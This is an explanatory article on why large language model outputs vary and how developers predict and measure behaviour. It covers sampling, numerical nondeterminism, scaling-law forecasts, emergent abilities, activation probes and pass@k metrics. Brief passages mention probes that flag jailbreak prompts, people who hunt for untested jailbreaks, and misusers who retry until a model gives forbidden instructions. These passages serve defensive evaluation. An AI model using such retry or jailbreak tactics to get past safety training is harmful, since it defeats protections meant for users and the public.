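# Predictability of large language model outputs and the use of repeated sampling in pre-release evaluation

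## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A second, much simpler program then picks one piece, usually at random, and the process repeats with the longer text. Two people who type the same question into a chatbot therefore often get different answers, and the company that trained the model can rarely predict exactly what it will write.

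Before release, developers can run the model many times and count how often it produces a given kind of output, such as refusing a harmless request or citing a book that does not exist. Researchers call this repeated sampling. What they can learn from it depends on why the outputs differ. Much of the variation is deliberate and comes from the random pick of each next word. Some of it is a side effect of how computers round numbers, and that part remains even when a user switches the random pick off.

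### From scores to text

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. To continue a prompt, the model first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary (engineers call these scores logits). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one:

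$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 every score doubles before the exponential, and the first token's probability rises to about 87%.

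| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%.) The temperature never changes which token is the favourite, only how often it wins.

The decoder, the program that picks the token, in effect lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number on that line. In the example at temperature 1, any number below 0.67 selects the first token, while 0.80 selects the second. The decoder adds the selected token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Developers also often shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group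 of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The number on the line is not truly random, because a pseudo-random number generator computes it from a starting value, the seed. The same seed yields the same series of numbers, so a draw is repeatable in principle if the scores are also the same. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that gives two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early model, the same seed, so that both sample the same text. A standard network applies the same operations in the same order to the same text, and chance enters with the draw. Hydari and Iqbal also correct the common misunderstanding that the network itself moves at random through possible lines of reasoning.

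A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting most software skips the random draw and always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always gives the same output.

### Wording and behaviour

Small chances add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer runs to 500 tokens, and at every step one token has a probability of 99%. The chance that a run follows the favourite all the way through is

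$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. This is still the single most likely text, but more than 99 runs in 100 will differ from it somewhere, and the average run takes a less likely token five times. With favourites at 99.9% the figure rises to 61%. Real models often face much closer choices than either of these. Each departure also changes the text on which all later scores depend, so the rest of the answer may go somewhere else entirely. And there are a great many places to go: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count up to about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of only 20 tokens.

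In a chat, a difference between runs may only change the wording. It can matter much more in an agent, a program that lets a model call tools and acts on the result. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-support agent can write a command to look up an order or to escalate the case to a human, and one early token determines which. In another, an agent writes a database query for active customers in one run and for active and pending customers in the next, so two nearly identical queries return different data.

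Exact wording, then, is close to hopeless as a target for prediction. Properties of the wording can be much easier. The probability that an output has some property $B$, given a prompt $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts $y$ that have it:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ has } B} p(y \mid x)$$

A model can be very likely to decline a request even though any particular refusal text is unlikely, because there are thousands of ways to word a refusal and their probabilities add up. If a model declines a certain request 95% of the time, a tester who sends that request a thousand times may collect a thousand different texts, about 950 of them refusals.

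A **trial** is one run of a model on one prompt or task; many authors call it a sample. A **behaviour** is a property that an output either has or lacks, such as refusing a request or inventing a source. A **grader** is the person, program or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour. The **behaviour rate** is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, over a stated distribution of prompts.

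A model's measured refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a weapon and 1% of requests about cooking. If 2% of the prompts concern weapons and the rest cooking, its refusal rate is about 3%. If the prompts split evenly, the same model's rate is about 50%. Measured rates also depend on the grader. A short program can check whether an answer contains a certain date, but two careful people may disagree about whether an answer is condescending.

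A stable rate also does not make the next trial predictable. When a behaviour depends on which of two almost equally likely tokens the model samples, a tester who knows the odds quite well can still mispredict about half of individual runs.

### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but users of commercial services and open serving software still get different answers to the same prompt. These differences come from the arithmetic used to compute the model's output.

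Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 plus 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a more extreme case in which eight numbers with a true sum of zero were shuffled 10,000 times and gave 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

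A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions for every token. A popular explanation for why their order differs between runs is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs these models, finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it, noting that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that are identical down to the last bit. The lab argues that the computation that produces a model's scores typically contains no step in which the order of additions depends on which core finishes first.

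What does change is the company a request keeps. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes the requests of many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the effect with a sum of four numbers on a processor with two cores. When the request is alone, the software splits the sum so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each core can take whole requests, and the software adds a, b, c and d one after another. Each method always gives the same result when repeated. But the user has no way of knowing which one the server will apply, because that depends on strangers. (Nothing leaks from one user's text into another's; only the rounding changes.)

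Most of these rounding differences are harmless, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another set-up, the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each, and the texts diverge from there. The gap between the two words' scores, from which the probabilities are computed, changed by only about an eighth. In the 16-bit number format the model used, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are an eighth apart, so one rounding step in one score could be enough to cause the change.

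Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety must have arisen later, since those 992 answers were still identical at that point.

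The experiment also shows that wording can vary while the behaviour being tested stays the same. All 1,000 answers give the birth date as 11 May 1918, so a tester whose grader checked only that date would have seen no variation.

The researchers then replaced the parts of the software whose order of additions depends on the batch with versions that always add in the same order, a property engineers call batch invariance. All 1,000 answers came out identical. This was one prompt on one model, but the test changed the suspected cause directly rather than relying on a correlation, and other sources of small numerical differences would have shown up as leftover variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for the serving program SGLang. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode gave between 1 and 18 distinct outputs,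 while the batch-invariant mode gave only one in every test.

### What the fix costs

Fixed ordering is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab on a small model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without fixed ordering and 55 seconds with it. Some optimisation reduced the 55 seconds to 42, still about 62% longer than without fixed ordering. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, also on a small model. The slowdown can be greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch invariance cut a server's output by up to 74% on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. With a 74% cut, the same job would take almost four times as long.

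Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, keeps the fast software but fixes the batch size, filling empty places with dummy entries. It processes each new prompt on its own before the answer begins. They report 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant serving. Their check for identical answers covered 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer, which seems limited given that a split appeared at token 103. But the check also required the token probabilities to match exactly, which would reveal a rounding difference long before it changed a word.

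Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow responses for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Batch-invariant processing of the whole group cut the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggests this is one reason repeatable generation is still largely used for debugging and verification, and LMSYS recommend their own version mainly for those purposes.

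### How large the numerical effect is

Another remedy is to calculate with more digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and repeated this in three number formats. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which makes test scores hard to compare. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem. In the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation of its accuracy was zero. Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning varied much less, presumably because a shorter text has fewer near ties at which runs can diverge. Running everything in 32 bits doubles the memory needed for the model's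 parameters, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing them in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities rather than the generated text. They ran exam questions 50 times in each configuration, in batches with other questions, on several small open models and four kinds of processor. Among the ten most likely candidates for each token, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only around 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

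The softmax formula explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

If the gap shifts by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, and a probability of 99% moves by about 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores fluctuate by similar amounts at all probabilities, and that the softmax step damps the fluctuation near 0% and 100%. They suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is, by counting the steps at which another token was close in probability to the leading one, but they have not yet turned this into a tested method.

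Fu and colleagues also conclude that numerical noise will have a non-negligible effect on text at temperatures above zero. That seems right for the wording of a particular answer, but I expect a smaller effect on behaviour rates. Random sampling already passes over a token with a 60% probability in about four runs out of ten, and shifting that probability by a percentage point or two adds little variation. However, they measured probabilities rather than finished texts, and their models were small and ran on single processors, so the question is open for large models spread over many machines.

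### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable

People often treat these three words as synonyms, and a good deal of confusion about language models follows from it.

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, so whether a model is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. Thinking Machines Lab point out that an ordinary server is deterministic if the input is the full set of requests it handles at one time, but not if the input is a single user's prompt. Determinism does not require greedy decoding. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used open serving program vLLM, gives an example at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, where the output stays the same whatever else is in the batch.

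Reproducing an output is harder for an outsider on another machine, who needs the model's parameters, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the decoding settings, the seed and usually the same equipment. Even with batch invariance on, vLLM guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software version, according to its *Reproducibility* page. Customers of a hosted model control few of these things, and the provider may change them without notice. With an agent, the outsider also needs a record of every web page, file and database entry as it stood during the original run, because the seed doesn't control their contents. Rebuilding the model itself is harder still. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the requirements, which include the exact training data, the training code, the random numbers drawn during training and the type of chip.

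Predictability is how much a person can know about an output before the run, and a deterministic model can still be unpredictable. A cryptographic hash function always turns the same file into the same short code, but nobody can tell what the code will be without computing it. The exact wording of a fully deterministic language model's answer is similarly hard to know in advance. A developer who has run a prompt knows the answer to that prompt for good, but knows little about the answer to the same prompt with one word changed, and users will type many prompts that no developer has tried. Conversely, a model that samples at temperature 1 can be highly predictable in the ways that matter to its users, if nearly all the texts it might produce share the properties they care about.

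Running each prompt once, with the temperature set to zero and batch invariance switched on, gives results that anyone with the same set-up can check. This works well for finding out whether a software change altered anything, but it can mislead developers about what users will see. In the three-token example, greedy decoding never produces the token with a score of 0, while sampling at temperature 1 produces it about once in eleven draws. If a harmful answer begins with that token, a greedy test will miss it however many times the tester repeats the run, but users of a product that samples at temperature 1 will encounter it regularly.

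## What can developers predict without running many trials?

Training a large model is expensive, and developers cannot sample from it until training ends, so they would like to predict its capabilities beforehand. Once the model exists, they would also like to predict how it will respond to a particular prompt without running that prompt hundreds of times. Researchers have developed methods for both problems, but these usually still require many trials, either of cheaper models or of similar prompts.

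### Forecasting a model's loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and a token given 10% contributes 2.30.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. Researchers call the relationship a scaling law, and one common form is

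$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers train a series of small models and choose the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit the results. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since even a perfect model cannot predict the next word of most sentences with certainty. If $b$ is −0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the first term to 89% of its original value, and 10,000 times as much reduces it to 63%.

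OpenAI used this formula to forecast the loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. The forecast was very close to the loss measured on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

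Few people care about loss for its own sake, and OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems. The formula was

$$-\,\mathrm{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where E stands for the average over problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem in 90% of trials and another in 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 3%.

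This method needs a pass rate above zero for every small model on every problem. If a small model solves a problem once in 5,000 trials, developers have to run many thousands of trials to find that out. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training finished. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. I think the omission of the hardest problems matters more than the miss on the easiest, because a new ability would first show up on problems that small models never solve.

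Simple extrapolation would have failed to predict GPT-4's result on a task called Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI reported that larger models had tended to score lower than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Are sudden abilities real?

A developer who knows a model's future loss still does not know which skills it will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

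"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" explains that a model's loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task because loss averages over an enormous range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. It also points out that nobody may know about an ability until someone types a prompt that brings it out. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

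Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In a standard set-up, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, without redesigning either, and it scored well above chance.

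In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
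|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, so a researcher who plotted it would see no sudden jump in ability. The right column stays near zero and then rises sharply.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) connects this idea to scaling laws. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters $N$, then multiplying the token probabilities gives a success rate of roughly

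$$\exp(-cN^{-\alpha}),$$

which has the same form as OpenAI's formula for coding problems. Suppose the quantity $cN^{-\alpha}$ starts at 9.2 and halves with each tenfold increase in size. The success rate then goes from 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. A tester who gives the smallest model a hundred questions will almost certainly record a score of zero, but one who runs a hundred thousand trials will probably see around ten successes and can start to draw a curve.

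Wei and colleagues had themselves seen some of this on six tasks, where the loss on the correct answers was improving even while small models' scores stayed near chance. But they noted that they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply. They also noted that scores jump on classification tasks too, where the model does not have to produce a long answer.

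Later work found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and also by the squared error of its probabilities. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. If this is right, a developer can forecast when a model will reach a given loss, but may not know how low the loss must fall before a skill appears that no model has yet shown.

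The strongest evidence I know of comes from following individual training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten runs learned it at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. In their example run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. The choice of metric cannot explain the jump, because probability is not a pass-or-fail score.

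To find the cause of the jump, the researchers then took the version of the model from just before it and replaced the attention patterns in 16 parts of the network with those from just after the jump. Attention patterns determine how strongly a model weighs each earlier token when it computes the next one. This swap recovered most of the missing performance.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar result for adding numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, training runs split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. The researchers could make improvement on the same task look either smooth or sudden by choosing which random seeds to plot.

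A developer may therefore be able to forecast the average result across training runs but not the result of a single run. Suppose a model learns a skill in three of ten runs at one size and in nine of ten at the next. The average rises smoothly, so a developer could forecast it. But if the developer trains its largest model only once, that model might still fail to learn the skill. These experiments used small models and simple tasks, so it is unclear how much chance affects what the largest models learn.

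The metric argument therefore explains some, but not all, of the famous jumps. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

### How large are the errors for specific tasks?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as loss fell. They did on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores were too noisy to tell, showed no trend, jumped, fell with scale, or changed direction.

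They also found that a trend in one laboratory's results may not appear in another's. Two projects trained models on some of the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Scores improved steadily in one project but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On another test, one project's models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar.

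Several groups have since reported usable forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit the score $Q$ directly to compute with

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use no fixed formula. They train a small neural network on the histories of many other training runs, show it the first 20% of a new run and have it predict the rest. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, add the length of the prompt to the formula, because worked examples in a prompt often improve the answers.

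| Study | Basis of the forecast | Average error, in points out of 100 | A bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models; the target used up to 6.7 times more compute | 2.0 over 12 benchmarks | 5.6 on school mathematics |
| Hu and colleagues | The first 20% of the same run | 2.0 over 66 tasks | 5.3 on yes-or-no questions |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 12 versions of two Llama-2 models | 1.0, 3.7 and 0.7 on three tasks, for the fitted models | 26 on common sense, for a model outside the fit |

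These errors are not directly comparable with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably, because the studies measured different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho tested whether a task's scores lie close to a particular kind of curve. A task on which every model scores between 50% and 53% would not meet that criterion, even though the next score would be easy to forecast to within a few points. Hu and colleagues report that on ten standard tests, always guessing the average score from their training data gives errors of only 2.4 to 8.8 points. Their network does much better on most of the tests, but on the yes-or-no questions it only reduces the error from 7.0 points to 5.3.

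The choice of data also matters. Krajewski and colleagues excluded all runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from their fits, because those results were too noisy. That is reasonable for forecasting a skill that small models already have, but it doesn't address abilities that appear suddenly. It also isn't clear that their formula is the right one. They compared it with a more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve, and each did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

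The results also differ because some forecasts extrapolate much further than others, over a factor of 1,000 in compute for OpenAI's coding forecast compared with 6.7 here. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the effect of this distance by predicting the largest Pythia model's performance from smaller models. On school mathematics problems, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves half of the problems, that is roughly 3 or 4 percentage points. For a model that solves 1% of them, the forecast could fall anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

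A developer can reduce these errors by trying more training settings on the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 combinations they got an accurate one, even from models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. Forecasts far beyond the fitted range still varied a lot between repetitions of the experiment. They also rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which holds only while the training data stay the same. This is a serious restriction because developers change their data often.

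Most of these studies examine models after their first stage of training, before developers teach them to follow instructions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied finished models instead. Using thousands of them, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed at each level of compute. They then checked whether 98% of the next generation of models also stayed within that limit. On four of six tests, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of 98%, but on hard mathematics newer models kept exceeding the limit. This method gives developers a plausible ceiling on a model's score rather than a forecast of the score itself.

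### Predicting the answer to one prompt

Once a model exists, a developer can use a probe to predict something about its answer to a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes while processing the prompt and later uses to score possible next tokens.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many prompts and save the activations for each one. They label each prompt by what the model wrote in response, for example whether it refused, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses only activations from the prompt, so the probe can make its prediction before the model produces any tokens.

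The researchers add an error guarantee with a method called conformal prediction. They test the probe on prompts that it has not seen and set a threshold, so that it makes a prediction only when the chance of being right is above a level the user has chosen. Suppose a probe is right on 70% of 1,000 such prompts, but on 93% of the 400 prompts where it is most confident. A user who wants at least 90% accuracy can then accept predictions for prompts like those 400 and run the model on the others. (The actual procedure also allows for the limited number of test prompts.)

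One warning system used the probes to detect prompts that would jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety training. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that this system reduced jailbreaks by 91%. To judge that result, a developer also needs to know how many harmless prompts the system blocks, since blocking every prompt would reduce jailbreaks by 100%. The probes also predicted the final answers of models that write out their reasoning first. Skipping the reasoning when the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% on average across 27 text-classification datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy.

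The guarantee holds on average, for prompts that resemble those used to set the threshold. It is weakest for people who write jailbreaks, because they try to find prompts that nobody has tested. The probes did work on unseen datasets, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover this experimental result.

Probes can also do worse than asking the model. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) compared ways to predict which of five ingredients a model would avoid when given a dish to cook. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would be right about 77% of the time. The best probe improved on this by 6.4 percentage points, while asking the model which ingredients it would personally use improved on it by 10.4 points, to 87.8%. This was a narrow test, but it suggests that a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing from the model.

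Even a perfect probe would make mistakes if the model samples its answers at random. If a prompt produces a behaviour with probability $q$, the best possible guess is right with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. Suppose 80% of prompts give the same outcome in 99 runs out of 100, and the other 20% produce the behaviour in half of runs. Then no method can correctly predict more than about 89% of single outcomes.

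Other researchers build predictors that do not need access to a model's activations, so customers of a hosted model can use them. PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, tests a language model together with a separate program that estimates the model's chance of success on each prompt. The benchmark measures how many prompts the program must reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit. A weaker model whose mistakes are easy to predict can therefore score better than a stronger one that fails at random.

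Zhou and colleagues, also in 2025, tried to make such predictions work on unfamiliar tasks. They rated each question on 18 general scales for what it demands, such as the kind of reasoning or knowledge involved, and used past results to estimate the level a model can handle on each scale. They then compared the question's demands with the model's estimated abilities to predict its probability of success. They report that this method was more accurate than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of tasks.

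People without such tools tend to judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who answers a hard physics question can presumably do simple arithmetic, but a language model that answers it may not be able to. In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations after seeing a model answer one question. When mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers led people to trust them on questions they got wrong. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but users may find the rarer mistakes harder to anticipate.

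### Is prediction impossible in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. He reasoned that a person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

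This argument seems roughly right for an unaided person trying to predict exact decisions. But a chess beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move can still predict who will win. Similarly, a person might not be able to write a model's proof of a theorem but could correctly predict that it will attempt one instead of refusing. The argument also leaves out that developers can run a copy of the model. With the same inputs, the same random numbers and the fixed order of arithmetic described earlier, the copy will do exactly what the original will do, so developers can predict the model's output without being as smart as it is.

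A related argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

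These theorems apply to methods that must work for all programs. They do not imply that any particular program is unpredictable, and engineers regularly prove things about particular programs. A language model with fixed parameters and a limit on the length of its answers always stops. It also accepts only a finite number of prompts, so in principle a developer could run them all. In practice there are far too many prompts to run and too many possible answers to list. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, and a method that needs less may still exist for the questions that matter.

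Agents are harder to predict because they can save notes and keep working. With unlimited time and memory, an agent could carry out any computation, so no general method could tell whether such agents will *ever* take a certain action. A developer can still find out whether an agent will take it within the next 10,000 steps by running a copy for 10,000 steps with the same inputs. But the developer rarely knows those inputs, because they depend on what users and websites will do.

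Turing's and Rice's theorems also concern predictions that are never wrong. They don't rule out an accurate estimate that a model will refuse 95% of a certain kind of request, because a developer who makes that estimate expects to be wrong about some individual requests.

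## What does repeating a test many times measure?

When a developer runs a model on the same task many times, the successes and failures can be summarized in ways that measure different things. If an agent completes a task in seven of ten trials, its success rate is 70%. At that rate, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in three attempts, but probably not in all three. This might be good enough for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but it isn't good enough for a bank that lets the agent move customers' money.

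### Average, pass@k and pass^k

The simplest summary is the average, which is the number of successes $c$ divided by the number of trials $n$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. A tester can estimate both from the same trials:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

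Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ trials out of $n$. Ten trials contain 120 groups of three. If seven trials succeeded and three failed, only one group is all failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five groups are all successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the pass@k estimator, warns that calculating pass@k as $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ from the measured success rate $\hat p$ gives too low a figure on average. If a model solves a task in half of its trials, the true pass@2 is 75%. A tester who runs two trials will see zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula then gives 0%, 75% or 100%, which averages 62.5%. Counting the share of two-trial groups that contain at least one success gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages 75%. Estimating pass^k as $\hat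 p^k$ gives too high a figure on average, which makes a model look more dependable than it is.

The difference shrinks with more trials. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model succeeds in 50 of 200 trials. Its pass@10 is 94.4% using the shortcut and 94.8% using the estimator. Evaluators can also calculate pass@1 and pass@100 from the same 200 trials, so they don't need to repeat the test for each value of $k$.

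The average suits cases where each request gets one attempt and all failures are about equally serious, for example when a company wants to know how many support tickets will still need a human. Pass@k suits work that is easy to check, such as code with automatic tests. It also suits the study of misuse, because a person who wants forbidden instructions from a model can keep asking and needs only one success. Pass^k suits unattended work where the same kind of task recurs and every failure reaches a customer.

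*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the shop's or airline's database after the conversation with the correct final state. The retail part has 115 tasks and gives the agent 15 tools, seven of which can change records, according to *CAST* (2026), which uses the same measure. Agents based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

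Neither pass@k nor pass^k can be calculated from a test's average score alone. An agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average score as an agent that solves each task in 70% of trials, but the two differ on both measures when k is greater than 1.

| | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 70% of tasks every time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | 97% | 34% |

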